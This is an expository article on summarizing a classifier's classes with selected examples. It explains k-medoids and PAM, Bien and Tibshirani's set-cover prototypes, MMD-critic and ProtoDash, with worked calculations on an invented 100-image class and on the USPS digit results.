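# Prototypes and criticisms: summarizing a classifier's learned classes with selected examples

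## What it means to summarize a class by examples

Prototypes and criticisms are real cases that an algorithm picks from a large collection so that people can form an idea of a category without looking through the whole collection. A prototype represents the category, or a part of it. A criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly. Statisticians and computer scientists developed the technique to make sense of large data sets, and people now also use it to explain classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories.

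A classifier takes in a case, such as a photograph, an email or a patient's record, and returns a label from a fixed list of categories. It usually learns its rule through training, which adjusts the program until its answers largely agree with a set of cases that already have labels, mostly assigned by people. "Class" can therefore mean two things. The labelled class of spaniels consists of the pictures labelled "spaniel" in the data. The learned class of spaniels consists of the pictures the trained model labels "spaniel", together with the features it uses to do so. If the model mislabels a spaniel as a setter, the picture belongs to the labelled class of spaniels and to the learned class of setters.

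The most obvious reason to look at ten cases instead of ten thousand is to save time. In *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) worked with 7,291 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They wanted a selection small enough for a specialist to examine and good enough to give a fair sense of the rest. At the setting that classified new digits best, their algorithm kept 7 of the 1,005 ones and 493 of the 1,194 zeros. People write 0s in more varied ways than 1s, so the number of images kept for each digit is itself informative. But that setting kept 3,372 images in all, nearly half the collection, which is too many for a summary. For display, they showed the first 88 images the algorithm chose. A good classifier can need far more examples than a person can take in.

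Averaging can also summarize a collection, but averaged images blur. Bien and Tibshirani compared averaged digits with their prototypes and found the prototypes sharper and more varied, since each was a single handwritten image. Averaging works even less well for words, because a blend of several hundred English words is not a word. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain models through real training cases, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) add that a real case is plausible by definition, whereas programs that generate new images often don't guarantee plausible ones.

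There is also a psychological reason to summarize a class by examples. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, point to studies of experienced firefighters, who match a new fire to typical cases in which certain actions usually worked. These studies are decent evidence that people reason from cases, but weaker evidence that they reason well from cases selected by an algorithm. The firefighters have lived through many fires and know how they ended, while someone looking at ten photographs has no such history.

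The oldest of these methods, k-medoids, divides a data set into groups and represents each by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw named it. Bien and Tibshirani (2011) instead looked for a small set of cases, meant mainly for people to read, such that nearly every member of a class has a prototype of its own class nearby. The Bayesian Case Model (2014) infers the groups, their prototypes and the features that matter to each group all at once. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued that prototypes alone rarely convey the gist of complex data, and introduced MMD-critic, which adds criticisms. In *ProtoDash*, Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017) kept the matching idea of MMD-critic and gave each prototype a weight for its importance.

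### Comparing cases

A typical picture is one that many others resemble, so the algorithm needs a numerical measure of resemblance. Comparing pixel with pixel can work for small scans of digits, but it works badly for photographs, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel but not the dog. Researchers therefore often compare embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a case internally. A neural network turns each picture into such a list before it assigns a label, and pictures that the network treats alike tend to end up with similar lists. In their work on dog breeds, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used lists of 2,048 numbers per photograph, which came from a network that other researchers had built, as Jitkrittum (2017) points out in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*

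A kernel is a function that turns two cases into one similarity. It gives 1 for a case with itself and a value near 0 for unrelated cases. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers and γ is a positive constant that the user sets. With γ = 1, two cases at distance 1 have similarity 0.37, and two cases at distance 3 have similarity 0.0001, which is nothing for practical purposes. A smaller γ stretches the range over which cases count as alike. Whoever picks the embedding and γ has thus already had a large say in which pictures will come out as typical.

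A cluster is a group of examples that lie close together under some measure of similarity. A subgroup is a set of examples that share an attribute people care about, such as skin colour, whether or not they lie close together. Suppose a clinic has photographs of moles, and the embedding mostly captures the shape of the mole. The photographs of dark-skinned patients will then be spread across the clusters, a few among the round moles and a few among the ragged ones. This subgroup is important, but it isn't a cluster, so an algorithm that picks prototypes by looking for clusters won't necessarily pick one from it.

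An outlier is a case far from nearly all others in the chosen feature space, but it isn't necessarily an error. For one breed of dog, MMD-critic's criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, which may well lie far from the colour ones and still be labelled correctly. A criticism also need not be an outlier. For another breed, the algorithm picked out dogs in costumes, which the paper describes as unusual but potentially frequent. A kind of picture that appears often is hardly an outlier, though a short list of prototypes can easily omit it.

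Readers have confused these terms from the start. The conference that accepted the MMD-critic paper also published the referees' reports (NIPS, 2016). One referee thought the paper was about examples on which a model performs badly, another called the criticisms outliers, and a third described them as aspects of the data that the prototypes do not capture. Only the third reading fits the method, which does not use a classifier's mistakes to choose criticisms.

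### A whole class or one decision

Explaining why a classifier called a particular mole malignant is different from explaining what it treats as malignant in general. Poché and colleagues call methods that explain a single decision local and methods that describe the model's general behaviour global. For a single decision, the natural example to show is the most similar training case. If the mole is unusual, that case will probably be unusual too and won't show what the rest of the class is like. A summary, which consists of the selected prototypes and any criticisms and weights, can describe the class well without including any case that resembles the mole.

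Some models classify new cases using the same prototypes that summarize their classes. Bien and Tibshirani, for example, also used their prototypes as a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives a new case the label of its closest prototype. That prototype is the reason for the decision, and the full list of prototypes, with the measure of distance, is the whole model. The prototypes therefore describe the classifier without further argument, whereas a neural network computes its labels without using a list of prototypes, so someone has to show that the prototypes chosen to summarize it describe it.

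### From the examples to the model

The papers that introduced these methods mostly present them as ways to understand data. Bien and Tibshirani wanted to help specialists make sense of their data sets, and MMD-critic is presented as a way to summarize complex data distributions. Later users often expect the methods to explain a model as well. *TraNCE* (2025), a method for explaining image networks, uses MMD-critic to choose training images for each concept the network is supposed to have, and presents the images as illustrations of how the network "interprets and classifies" those concepts. Drawing a conclusion about a model from a selection of data requires four premises.

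1. The chosen cases represent the class in the data.
2. The algorithm that chooses them compares cases in the same way as the model does.
3. The criticisms mark what the prototypes miss.
4. From cases chosen in this way, people infer the model's behaviour correctly.

Therefore the summary tells people what the model has learned.

The fourth premise depends on the other three, which complicates testing it. If people look at a summary and then predict the model's behavior wrongly, the people may be at fault, or the algorithm may have grouped the pictures by background while the model classified them by ear shape.

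Without premise 2, the argument supports a conclusion only about the labelled class. People would learn what pictures of spaniels look like in the collection, which they might already know. Poché and colleagues report that researchers mostly select prototypes without relying on the model, and that such prototypes give an overview of the data set.

Premise 3 is limited because a criticism is always a case from the collection. It can show that the prototypes left out the dogs in costumes, but not that the collection has no puppies. If the model does something strange with puppies, no criticism will reveal it.

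Poché and colleagues mention a simple way for premise 4 to fail. A person shown two things that are red and round may conclude that the model groups them by colour when it uses shape, even though the examples are faithful to the model. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called a method interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". This definition can be applied to a trained classifier by showing people the summary, then a new picture, and asking which label the classifier will return. That is a stricter test than asking whether they found the examples helpful.

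*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives a small example of the whole inference. It applies MMD-critic to photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. Many of the criticisms showed planes on a white background, and the paper concludes that the sky is important for the class. That may be true, but the run establishes only that the prototypes represented white-background planes badly under the similarity measure used. One could test whether a classifier relies on the sky by swapping the backgrounds and checking whether its labels change. Inferring the sky's importance from the criticisms requires premises 2 and 4, and nobody had checked either.

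A more cautious use of the same cases needs fewer assumptions. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) suggests looking at how a model behaves on typical and atypical examples. One runs the classifier on the prototypes and criticisms and records its predictions. Premise 2 is then unnecessary, because the predictions are the model's own, whatever similarity measure guided the choice of examples. But extending ten predictions to the thousands of other pictures requires some reason to think that the model treats similar pictures alike, which again raises the question of whose similarity is meant. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that explanations produced after training can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation, and summaries by example are not exempt.

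### An invented class of 100 images

The methods can be compared on the same small, made-up class of 100 images, all with the same label. The images fall into three groups: A with 70 images, B with 25 and C with 5. The kernel gives similarity 1 for an image with itself, 0.8 for two different images of the same group, and 0 for two images of different groups. For example, the class could be one breed of dog, shown outdoors (A), indoors (B) and in costume (C).

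An image's average similarity to the whole class, itself included, roughly measures how typical it is. This average is (1 + 69 × 0.8)/100 = 0.562 for an image in A, (1 + 24 × 0.8)/100 = 0.202 for one in B, and (1 + 4 × 0.8)/100 = 0.042 for one in C. By this measure, an image from A is more than thirteen times as typical as one from C, and a method that selected only the most typical images would choose all seventy images in A before any from B or C.

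Drawing at random does better than that, but not well. If someone draws ten of the hundred images, the chance that none comes from C is about 58 per cent, and with three images it is about 86 per cent. Someone relying on such a sample would probably not learn that the costumed dogs exist.

The five images of C lie close together, so they form a cluster. Each is also an outlier by the definition above, because its similarity to 95 of the other 99 images is 0. Whether C is also a subgroup depends on whether anyone cares about what its images share.

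The example is simpler than real data in two ways that affect what it can show. Its similarities drop from 0.8 to 0 at the edge of a group, while real similarities decrease gradually. The members of each group are also interchangeable, so the example can show how many cases a method selects from each group, but not which image in a group makes the best prototype.

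## Prototypes as centres and as cover: k-medoids and set cover

K-medoids treats the choice of prototypes as a minimization problem. The user fixes a number k and a distance d between cases, and the algorithm looks for the set M of k real cases that makes

L(M) = Σᵢ min_{m ∈ M} d(xᵢ, m)

as small as possible. In words: for each case xᵢ, find the nearest chosen case, note the distance, and add up these distances over the whole collection. The cases that share a nearest chosen case form a group. In the best solution each chosen case is the medoid of its group, since otherwise putting the medoid in its place would lower the sum.

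For the invented class of 100 images, let the distance be 1 minus the similarity, so that two images are 0.2 apart if they belong to the same group and 1 apart if they don't. With a single prototype from A, the total distance from each image to its nearest prototype is 69 × 0.2 + 30 × 1 = 43.8, against 79.8 for one from B and 95.8 for one from C. The best two prototypes are one from A and one from B, with a total of 23.6, and the best three are one from each group, with a total of 19.4. A fourth prototype from any group removes only its own distance of 0.2, so three is a sensible number in this example. With real data the total usually falls more smoothly, and the user has to pick k without such a clear signal.

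K-means, the better-known relative of k-medoids, represents each group by the average of its members instead of by one of them. Averaged photographs make much worse prototypes than averaged digits, and Tiwari, Mayclin and colleagues (2020), in *BanditPAM*, describe the mean image as visually random noise. If the algorithm works on embeddings, the average is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any photograph, so there is nothing to show. A medoid is always a case from the collection, so anyone can look at it.

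K-medoids also works on data that can't be averaged, such as computer programs, because it needs only a distance between each pair of cases. Kaufman and Rousseeuw designed it in the 1980s for tables of dissimilarities, which could come from people's subjective judgements. Tiwari and colleagues ran it on 3,360 different solutions to a programming exercise from Code.org, measuring the distance between two programs by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. They suggest that a teacher could write feedback on the medoids and refer each student to the medoid nearest their own solution.

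However, the less compact a group is, the less representative its medoid is. If a class has more than k clusters, a medoid can be a case that lies between them.

### The swap algorithm

There are 161,700 ways to choose three images out of 100, and a computer can try them all. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in reasonable time as the collection grows. As Vidal and Ferry point out, this doesn't make such problems hopeless in practice. Tiwari, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BanditPAM++*, mention an exact approach that gets within 0.1 per cent of the optimum on a million points, although it takes several hours and handles only one kind of distance. Most people use an approximate algorithm called Partitioning Around Medoids, or PAM, which Kaufman and Rousseeuw published in 1987:

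1. Compute the distance between every two cases and store the results in a table.
2. Choose as the first medoid the case with the smallest total distance to all others. Then add medoids one at a time, each time taking the case that lowers the cost most, until there are k.
3. For every pair of a medoid and a non-medoid, work out how the cost would change if they traded places. Make the trade that lowers the cost most.
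4. Repeat step 3 until no trade lowers the cost.

On the invented class, step 2 already finds one image from each group, and step 3 has nothing to improve. If step 3 instead starts with three medoids from A, the k-medoids objective is 43.4. The best trade replaces one of them with an image from B and lowers the objective to 23.4. The next replaces another with an image from C and lowers it to 19.4, after which no trade helps.

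The algorithm can stop at a selection that no single trade improves but that is not the best. If the distances obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), the total distance from points to their nearest medoids is at most five times the lowest possible. The gap is usually far smaller. Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, ran PAM on 59 problems with known optima, on a scale where the optimum scores 0 per cent and the average random selection scores 100. Starting from random medoids, PAM averaged 1.6 per cent, and with ten restarts it found the exact optimum on 33 of the 59 problems.

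A simpler procedure did much worse on the same problems. It assigns each case to its nearest medoid, finds the new medoid of each group, and repeats, much as k-means does. From random starts it averaged 56 per cent and never found an optimum. Schubert and Rousseeuw explain that a new medoid has to serve its whole current group, so the procedure misses medoids that would be better overall if some members moved to a neighbouring group, where they would fit almost as well. Both procedures are called k-medoids, so readers of such a summary should ask which one produced it.

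### Making it faster

Step 3 is the slowest part of PAM. There are k(n − k) possible trades among n cases, and evaluating each one requires a pass through the collection, so a round takes about k(n − k)² operations. The table of distances also uses a lot of memory. The first version ran on computers with 64 kilobytes of memory and could handle about 150 cases.

Schubert and Rousseeuw eliminated the factor k from the running time. Removing a medoid affects only the cases whose nearest medoid it was, so one pass through the collection is enough to calculate the effect of replacing each of the k medoids with a given candidate. Their first version, FastPAM1, makes the same trades as PAM. Their second, FasterPAM, makes the first helpful trade it finds instead of searching for the best one, and its final selections are about as good. On 1,600 cases from a collection of plant leaves, with k = 200,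 the trading phase took 151 seconds with PAM, 2.4 seconds with FastPAM1 and 0.17 seconds with FasterPAM.

FasterPAM still needs the full table of distances, which for 60,000 images has 3.6 billion entries. BanditPAM avoids this by estimating each candidate's benefit from a random batch of cases, discarding the candidates that are clearly worse, and computing more distances only for the rest. Under assumptions about how the distances vary, it makes the same choices as PAM with high probability. Tiwari and colleagues report that it needed up to 200 times fewer distance computations and that, on 70,000 handwritten digits, it ran four times as fast as FastPAM1. BanditPAM++ reuses distances from earlier steps and ran more than ten times as fast as BanditPAM on a standard collection of small photographs.

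These figures depend a good deal on the data. *OneBatchPAM* (de Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithms on five data sets of about 4,000 to 20,000 cases, and BanditPAM++ took between 9 and 29 times as long as FasterPAM. Those cases had at most 96 features each, so each distance was quick to compute, which is probably why computing fewer distances didn't save time. The paper's own algorithm compares every case with one random sample, fixed at the start. It took about 15 per cent of FasterPAM's time, and the total distance from cases to their medoids was 1.7 per cent higher. In theory, a faster method needn't have a much weaker guarantee either. *Local Search for Clustering in Almost-linear Time* (2025) gives a version of the swap method for distances along a network. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the network's size, and its bound is about six times the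 optimum instead of five.

The 1.7 per cent could matter more for a summary than it seems. De Mathelin and colleagues warn that the sample may miss a small group far from everything else, and the algorithm may then leave that group without a medoid. Suppose the five costumed dogs belonged to a class of 10,000 images instead of 100. With k = 10, the recommended sample has about 1,150 images, and the chance that it contains none of the five is about 54 per cent. Leaving them without a medoid would hardly change the total distance from images to their nearest medoids, because five images in 10,000 contribute almost nothing to it, but a reader of the summary may need to see them.

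Someone summarizing a single class can often avoid this risk by using every example instead of a sample. On 5,620 handwritten digits with k = 10, the original PAM took 30 seconds, and FasterPAM, from a random start, took a little over two. Most labelled classes are no larger than that dataset.

### Covering a class with balls

Bien and Tibshirani started from a different idea of a good selection. Around each prototype they draw a ball of radius ε, which contains every case at a distance less than ε from it. A good set of prototypes for the spaniels has balls that contain as many spaniels and as few other dogs as possible, and it uses few prototypes. The algorithm minimizes

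Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ × (number of prototypes).

Here ξᵢ is 1 if case i has no prototype of its own class within ε, and 0 otherwise. ηᵢ is the number of prototypes of other classes within ε of case i, so a setter within ε of three spaniel prototypes adds 3. λ is the penalty for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set it to 1/n, which is so small that it only affects the choice between selections that do equally well on the other two terms.

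If there were no other classes and every case had to be covered, this would be the set-cover problem from computer science, which is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain everything. That problem is also NP-hard, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy algorithm. At each step, it scores every possible prototype by the number of cases of its class that it would newly cover, minus the number of wrong-class cases in its ball, minus λ. It adds the prototype with the highest score and stops when no score is above zero.

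For the invented class, suppose that ε = 0.5, λ = 1/100, and no image of another class lies nearby. An image from A covers 70 images and scores 69.99. An image from B then scores 24.99, and one from C scores 4.99. Every image now has a prototype within 0.5, so a fourth prototype would score −0.01. The algorithm therefore stops at three, a number that was not set in advance.

The radius ε largely determines how many prototypes the algorithm selects. With ε = 0.2 or less, no two images are close enough to cover each other, and the algorithm keeps all 100. With ε above 1, any image covers the whole class, so the algorithm keeps only one, which could be an atypical image such as a dog in costume. Bien and Tibshirani suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means hiding each part of the data in turn and seeing which radius classifies the hidden cases best. That is a sensible way to get a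 good classifier, but the same radius may not give a good summary.

### The handwritten digits

Bien and Tibshirani tested their method on the US Postal Service digits, comparing images with a tangent distance, which largely ignores small changes such as the thickness or slant of a stroke. At its best setting, the method used fewer than half of the 7,291 training images as prototypes and misclassified 50 of 2,007 new digits (2.49 per cent). Labelling each new digit like its nearest neighbour among all the training images misclassified 62 (3.09 per cent). Bien and Tibshirani acknowledge that picking the best setting by its test error understates its error, but the prototypes still did about as well as the full training set.

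| Digit | Training images | Prototypes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | 493 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,005 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 731 | 661 | 90% |
| 3 | 658 | 551 | 84% |
| 4 | 652 | 324 | 50% |
| 5 | 556 | 486 | 87% |
| 6 | 664 | 217 | 33% |
| 7 | 645 | 101 | 16% |
| 8 | 542 | 378 | 70% |
| 9 | 644 | 154 | 24% |

The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and only four images of other digits. The average distance between two ones is less than half that for any other digit, and since every ball has the same radius, a class with little variety needs few balls. With k-medoids, the number of prototypes doesn't indicate how varied a class is, because the user chooses that number.

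For the 2s, however, the algorithm kept nine images out of ten, which is hardly a summary. Across all the digits, each of the 2,914 prototypes after the first 458 covered only itself. Because λ is so small, covering one more image lowers the objective by 1 while adding a prototype raises it by only 1/7,291, so every isolated image far enough from the other digits becomes its own prototype. With λ above 1, the algorithm would not have added any of those 2,914, but the classifier would have made more errors. Bien and Tibshirani showed the start of the greedy list, and also made a smaller selection by enlarging ε until about a hundred prototypes remained. The list can be cut short because the greedy algorithm ranks its prototypes. K-medoids gives no such ranking, since its best four medoids need not include its best three.

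### Where the two methods part

On the invented class, both methods reach the five costumed dogs at the third pick, whereas three images drawn at random would usually miss them. The methods choose differently if A consists of two halves of 35 images, with a distance of 0.2 within each half and 0.4 between them. The best three medoids are then one from each half of A and one from B, with a total distance of 23.4 from images to their nearest medoids. Replacing one of the A medoids with a costumed dog would raise the total to 26.4, because a small reduction in distance for 35 images outweighs a large reduction for five. Set cover with ε = 0.5 still chooses one image each from A, B and C, because an image's distance from its prototype doesn't matter once the image lies inside the ball.

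In the original example, if five images of another breed, also in costume, lay within ε of the dogs in C, a prototype from C would cover five images of its own class and five of the other, and would score −0.01. Set cover would therefore leave C out. K-medoids, run on the one class, would still include it, because its calculation doesn't use the other breed's images.

Considering the other classes when choosing prototypes helps classification, at least where classes overlap. In *Classification by Set Cover* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2009), an earlier version of the work, k-medoids drew an erratic boundary between three overlapping classes of simulated points, and set cover followed the true boundary much better. Results on real data varied. On a small set of heart-disease records, set cover misclassified 13.3 per cent of new cases with 4 prototypes, and k-medoids 24.4 per cent with 20, both using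 the same distance. On a set of wines, k-medoids misclassified 1.7 per cent with 39 prototypes, and set cover 6.8 per cent with 3. On recordings of vowels, set cover kept all 352 training cases as prototypes.

The penalty for wrong-class cases leads a summary to show the clear cases of a class and drop the doubtful ones. Bien and Tibshirani note that their selection of 7s avoids those that look too much like a 1. In a collection of proteins, set cover left whole branches of a small class of 45 without a prototype, because every member of those branches had too many proteins of the other class nearby. Such a summary suits someone who wants to learn what a 7 looks like, but someone who wants to know where a class starts to resemble its neighbours also needs the list of uncovered cases.

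Neither selection shows how large the groups are. The three chosen images stand for 70, 25 and 5 images, and a person seeing them side by side could conclude that a third of the dogs wear costumes. The numbers are easy to get, since k-medoids assigns every image to a medoid and the greedy algorithm counts the images that each prototype newly covers. Bien and Tibshirani printed these counts above their digits, and in another display they drew prototypes larger if they covered more images.

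## Prototypes that match the distribution: MMD-critic and ProtoDash

K-medoids and set cover aim to leave as few photographs as possible far from a prototype. MMD-critic, by Kim and colleagues, instead aims for a set of prototypes with the same overall make-up as the class. If 70 per cent of the photographs show dogs outdoors, about 70 per cent of the prototypes should too. ProtoDash has the same aim but can give prototypes unequal weights, so a single photograph can stand for most of the class.

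### Measuring the mismatch

Usually nobody has sorted the images into groups beforehand, so an algorithm can't compare percentages. Instead, for any image x, it can compare x's average similarity to the whole class with x's average similarity to the prototypes. If the class average is higher, the prototypes include too few images like x, and if it is lower, they include too many. The difference between the two averages, as a function of x, is called the witness function, and MMD-critic later uses it to choose criticisms.

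The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, condenses these differences into one number. For a class of n images and a set S of m prototypes,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{s∈S} k(xᵢ, s) + (1/m²) Σ_{s∈S} Σ_{t∈S} k(s, t).

The squared MMD is the average similarity within the class, plus the average similarity among the prototypes, minus twice the average similarity between the class and the prototypes. Each average includes pairs of an image with itself.

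The average similarity within the invented class is 0.446, since 70 images average 0.562, 25 average 0.202 and 5 average 0.042. If the only prototype is an image from A, MMD² is 0.446 + 1 − 2 × 0.562 = 0.322. If it is a costumed dog from C, MMD² is 0.446 + 1 − 2 × 0.042 = 1.362.

*Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Pronzato, 2021) gives an inequality that shows what a small MMD means in practice. For a numerical property of the images, such as the size of the dog in the frame, the average over the prototypes differs from the average over the class by at most the MMD times a constant. The constant is small if the property varies smoothly under the kernel, but if two images can be nearly identical under the kernel and still differ a lot in the property, the constant is large and the inequality is of little use. A selection can therefore match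 the class closely under the kernel and still get the mix of backgrounds wrong if the embedding barely captures backgrounds.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A few prototypes won't bring it to zero, so in practice people use it to compare selections.

### Relevance minus redundancy

The average similarity within the class doesn't depend on the prototypes. To make MMD² small, the algorithm can therefore ignore it and make the rest large:

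J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{s∈S} k(xᵢ, s) − (1/m²) Σ_{s∈S} Σ_{t∈S} k(s, t).

The part before the minus sign measures relevance, which is high if the prototypes resemble many images in the class. The part after it measures redundancy, which is high if the prototypes resemble one another. Subtracting redundancy keeps the algorithm from choosing only the most typical images.

As with k-medoids, finding the best set of m prototypes means searching an enormous number of combinations. The problem is still hard if the prototypes can lie anywhere instead of being picked from the collection. *Stationary MMD Points for Cubature* (2025) notes that the MMD is non-convex in the positions of the points, which generally rules out finding the global minimum. MMD-critic uses a greedy search that starts with no prototypes. At each step, it computes J with each remaining image added and keeps the image that gives the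 highest J, until it has m prototypes.

For the invented class, one image from A scores 1.124 − 1 = 0.124, while images from B and C score below zero. For the second pick, another image from A would bring the score to 0.224, one from B to 0.264 and one from C to 0.104, so the algorithm picks one from B. An image from B resembles far fewer images than one from A, but it has nothing in common with the prototype already chosen, so redundancy drops from 1 to 0.5. The full sequence is as follows.

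| Pick | Group | Relevance | Redundancy | J | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.124 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.322 |
| 2 | B | 0.764 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.182 |
| 3 | A | 0.884 | 0.511 | 0.373 | 0.073 |
| 4 | A | 0.944 | 0.550 | 0.394 | 0.052 |
| 5 | A | 0.980 | 0.584 | 0.396 | 0.050 |
| 6 | B | 0.884 | 0.478 | 0.406 | 0.040 |
| 7 | A | 0.918 | 0.502 | 0.416 | 0.030 |
| 8 | A | 0.944 | 0.525 | 0.419 | 0.027 |
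| 9 | C | 0.848 | 0.427 | 0.421 | 0.025 |

K-medoids and set cover reached the costumed dogs at the third pick, and MMD-critic reaches them at the ninth. The reason is visible if one rewrites MMD² for this example as

0.8 × (sum of the squared differences in shares) + 0.2 × (1/m − 1/100),

where the shares are the fractions of A, B and C in the class and among the prototypes. For a given number of prototypes only the shares matter. Three prototypes with one from each group would have shares of a third each, far from 70, 25 and 5 per cent. Nine prototypes with six from A, two from B and one from C have shares of 67, 22 and 11 per cent, which is as near as nine can get.

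So someone who looks at all nine images can tell roughly how common each kind is, even without counts. Someone who looks at only the first five sees four outdoor dogs and one indoor dog, and can't tell that the class includes dogs in costumes. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the class should get one prototype in twenty, but most summaries have fewer than twenty prototypes.

### The guarantee and its condition

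An early pick in a greedy search may rule out a better combination. Kim and colleagues rely on a theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues (1978), which guarantees that the greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score if the score has three properties. The empty selection must score zero. The score must be monotone, meaning that adding a prototype never lowers it. It must also be submodular, meaning that an image adds at least as much to a small selection as to a larger one that contains the small one.

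To prove this, suppose the best m prototypes score F. Adding all of them to the current selection would raise its score to at least F, because the score is monotone. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least 1/m of the remaining gap to F by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the gap, and after m picks at most 1/e of the original gap remains, or about 37 per cent.

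J doesn't have these properties for every kernel. Kim and colleagues prove that it is monotone and submodular if all similarities are non-negative, every image has the same similarity to itself, an image's similarities to all the others add up to less than its similarity to itself, and no two different images have a similarity above

1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

of that self-similarity. For 100 images the limit is 1/1,019,797, or about one in a million. For 1,000 images it is about one in a billion. A Gaussian kernel can always meet it, because a large enough γ makes all the similarities between different images as small as one likes. With 100 images and γ = 1, no two images may be closer than about 3.7.

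Under such a kernel, images have almost no similarity to one another, so the choice of prototypes hardly matters. If different images had no similarity at all, any m prototypes would score exactly 2/n − 1/m. With similarities up to the limit, the scores of two same-size selections from 100 images differ by less than three millionths. Ten random images would be practically as good as the best ten, so a proof that the greedy search does well there is of little use.

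The empty selection scores 0 by definition, but under this condition a single image scores about −0.98. The score therefore drops at the first pick and rises only afterwards, so the two properties hold only among selections that already contain an image. The best ten images score about −0.08, and 63 per cent of that is about −0.05, which is higher than the best score and so cannot be a lower bound.

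The kernel of the invented class is far from meeting the condition, since its similarity within a group is 0.8. J isn't monotone there, because adding a costumed dog to a single image from A lowers the score from 0.124 to 0.104. It isn't submodular either, because a second image from A adds 0.100 if the selection is one image from A, but 0.109 if it also includes one from B. The greedy search still reaches the highest possible score for each size from one to nine, which can be checked by scoring every combination of counts from the three groups.

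The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a kernel that violates it may still work well, as this one does. But the 63 per cent guarantee doesn't apply to any kernel one would want to use for a summary, so confidence in the search has to come from running it. Kim and colleagues leave weaker conditions to future work. Xplique, a library of explanation methods, uses a Gaussian kernel by default. Its documentation tells users that any other kernel must satisfy the condition of the 2016 paper, but a kernel that did so would treat no two images as similar.

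Pronzato gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on submodularity. For several algorithms of this family, including greedy minimization of the MMD, the approximation error falls in proportion to 1/m as the number m of selected cases grows. When the selected cases are weighted equally, his result requires that the best match to the distribution, among all weightings of the candidates that sum to one, has no negative weights. That holds when a class supplies its own prototypes, because the whole class, equally weighted, matches itself exactly. The result describes how quickly the match improves as cases are added, but it doesn't establish that a given ten images are nearly the best ten. In his numerical examples, the errors were smaller than the bounds suggest.

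### The test on handwritten digits

Kim and colleagues tested their selections in a small pilot study with people and, on a larger scale, with a nearest-prototype classifier on the US Postal Service digits. They measured similarity between images with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, and plotted the classifier's error rate on new digits against the number of prototypes, up to about 4,000. The baselines were k-medoids and Bien and Tibshirani's set cover method.

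MMD-critic ran with two kernels. The global kernel is a Gaussian kernel applied to all the digits together. The local kernel is the same, except that it sets the similarity between images with different labels to 0, so each digit gets prototypes that match its own images. Within a single class, the two kernels are identical.

Kim and colleagues describe the results as comparable to the baselines or better, with the global kernel slightly ahead of the local one. They add that MMD-critic was particularly good at choosing its first few prototypes. Those matter most for a summary, because a reader will look at only a few digits, not 4,000. All the plotted errors are above the 2.49 per cent that Bien and Tibshirani reported for set cover, probably because Bien and Tibshirani used a tangent distance instead of raw pixels. The choice of distance thus seems to have affected accuracy more than the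 choice of selection method.

The version of the paper that the referees read apparently ranked the kernels differently from the published one. One referee of Kim and colleagues wrote that the local version beat the baselines, mainly with fewer than 1,000 prototypes. Another asked whether the local kernel required the test labels, and suggested calling it an oracle or upper limit. The objection is right, because although choosing prototypes with the local kernel takes only the training labels, comparing a new digit with them takes the new digit's label, which the classifier is supposed to predict. A new 7 would have similarity 0 to every prototype that isn't a 7, so the classifier would always be right. In a footnote to the published paper, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the local kernel trivially achieves perfect accuracy. For the published ranking, they therefore compare new digits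 with the prototypes using the global kernel, whichever kernel chose the prototypes.

Even the fair version tests only half of the method, because the classifier uses the prototypes but not the criticisms. Low error with a given number of prototypes also doesn't show that a person would learn much from seeing them, since images near the border between two digits help a classifier but may be poor examples of either digit.

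### ProtoDash: prototypes with weights

MMD-critic can express that outdoor dogs are common only by showing many of them. Gurumoorthy and colleagues replaced the equal shares of 1/m by a weight wⱼ for each prototype, which can be any number that isn't negative. They could have allowed negative weights, which would match the class more closely, but a photograph that counts as minus 0.1 of a class would be hard to interpret. The quantity to maximize is

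l(w) = Σⱼ wⱼ μⱼ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(i, j),

where μⱼ is the average similarity of image j to the class. MMD² equals the average similarity within the class minus 2 × l(w), so this is MMD-critic's objective with free weights. The search goes like this:

1. For each image j not yet chosen, compute the gradient gⱼ = μⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢ k(i, j), where the sum runs over the current prototypes.
2. Add the image with the largest gradient.
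3. Recompute the weights of all the prototypes, so that l(w) is as large as possible with no weight below zero.
4. Repeat until there are m prototypes, or until l(w) grows by less than a threshold.

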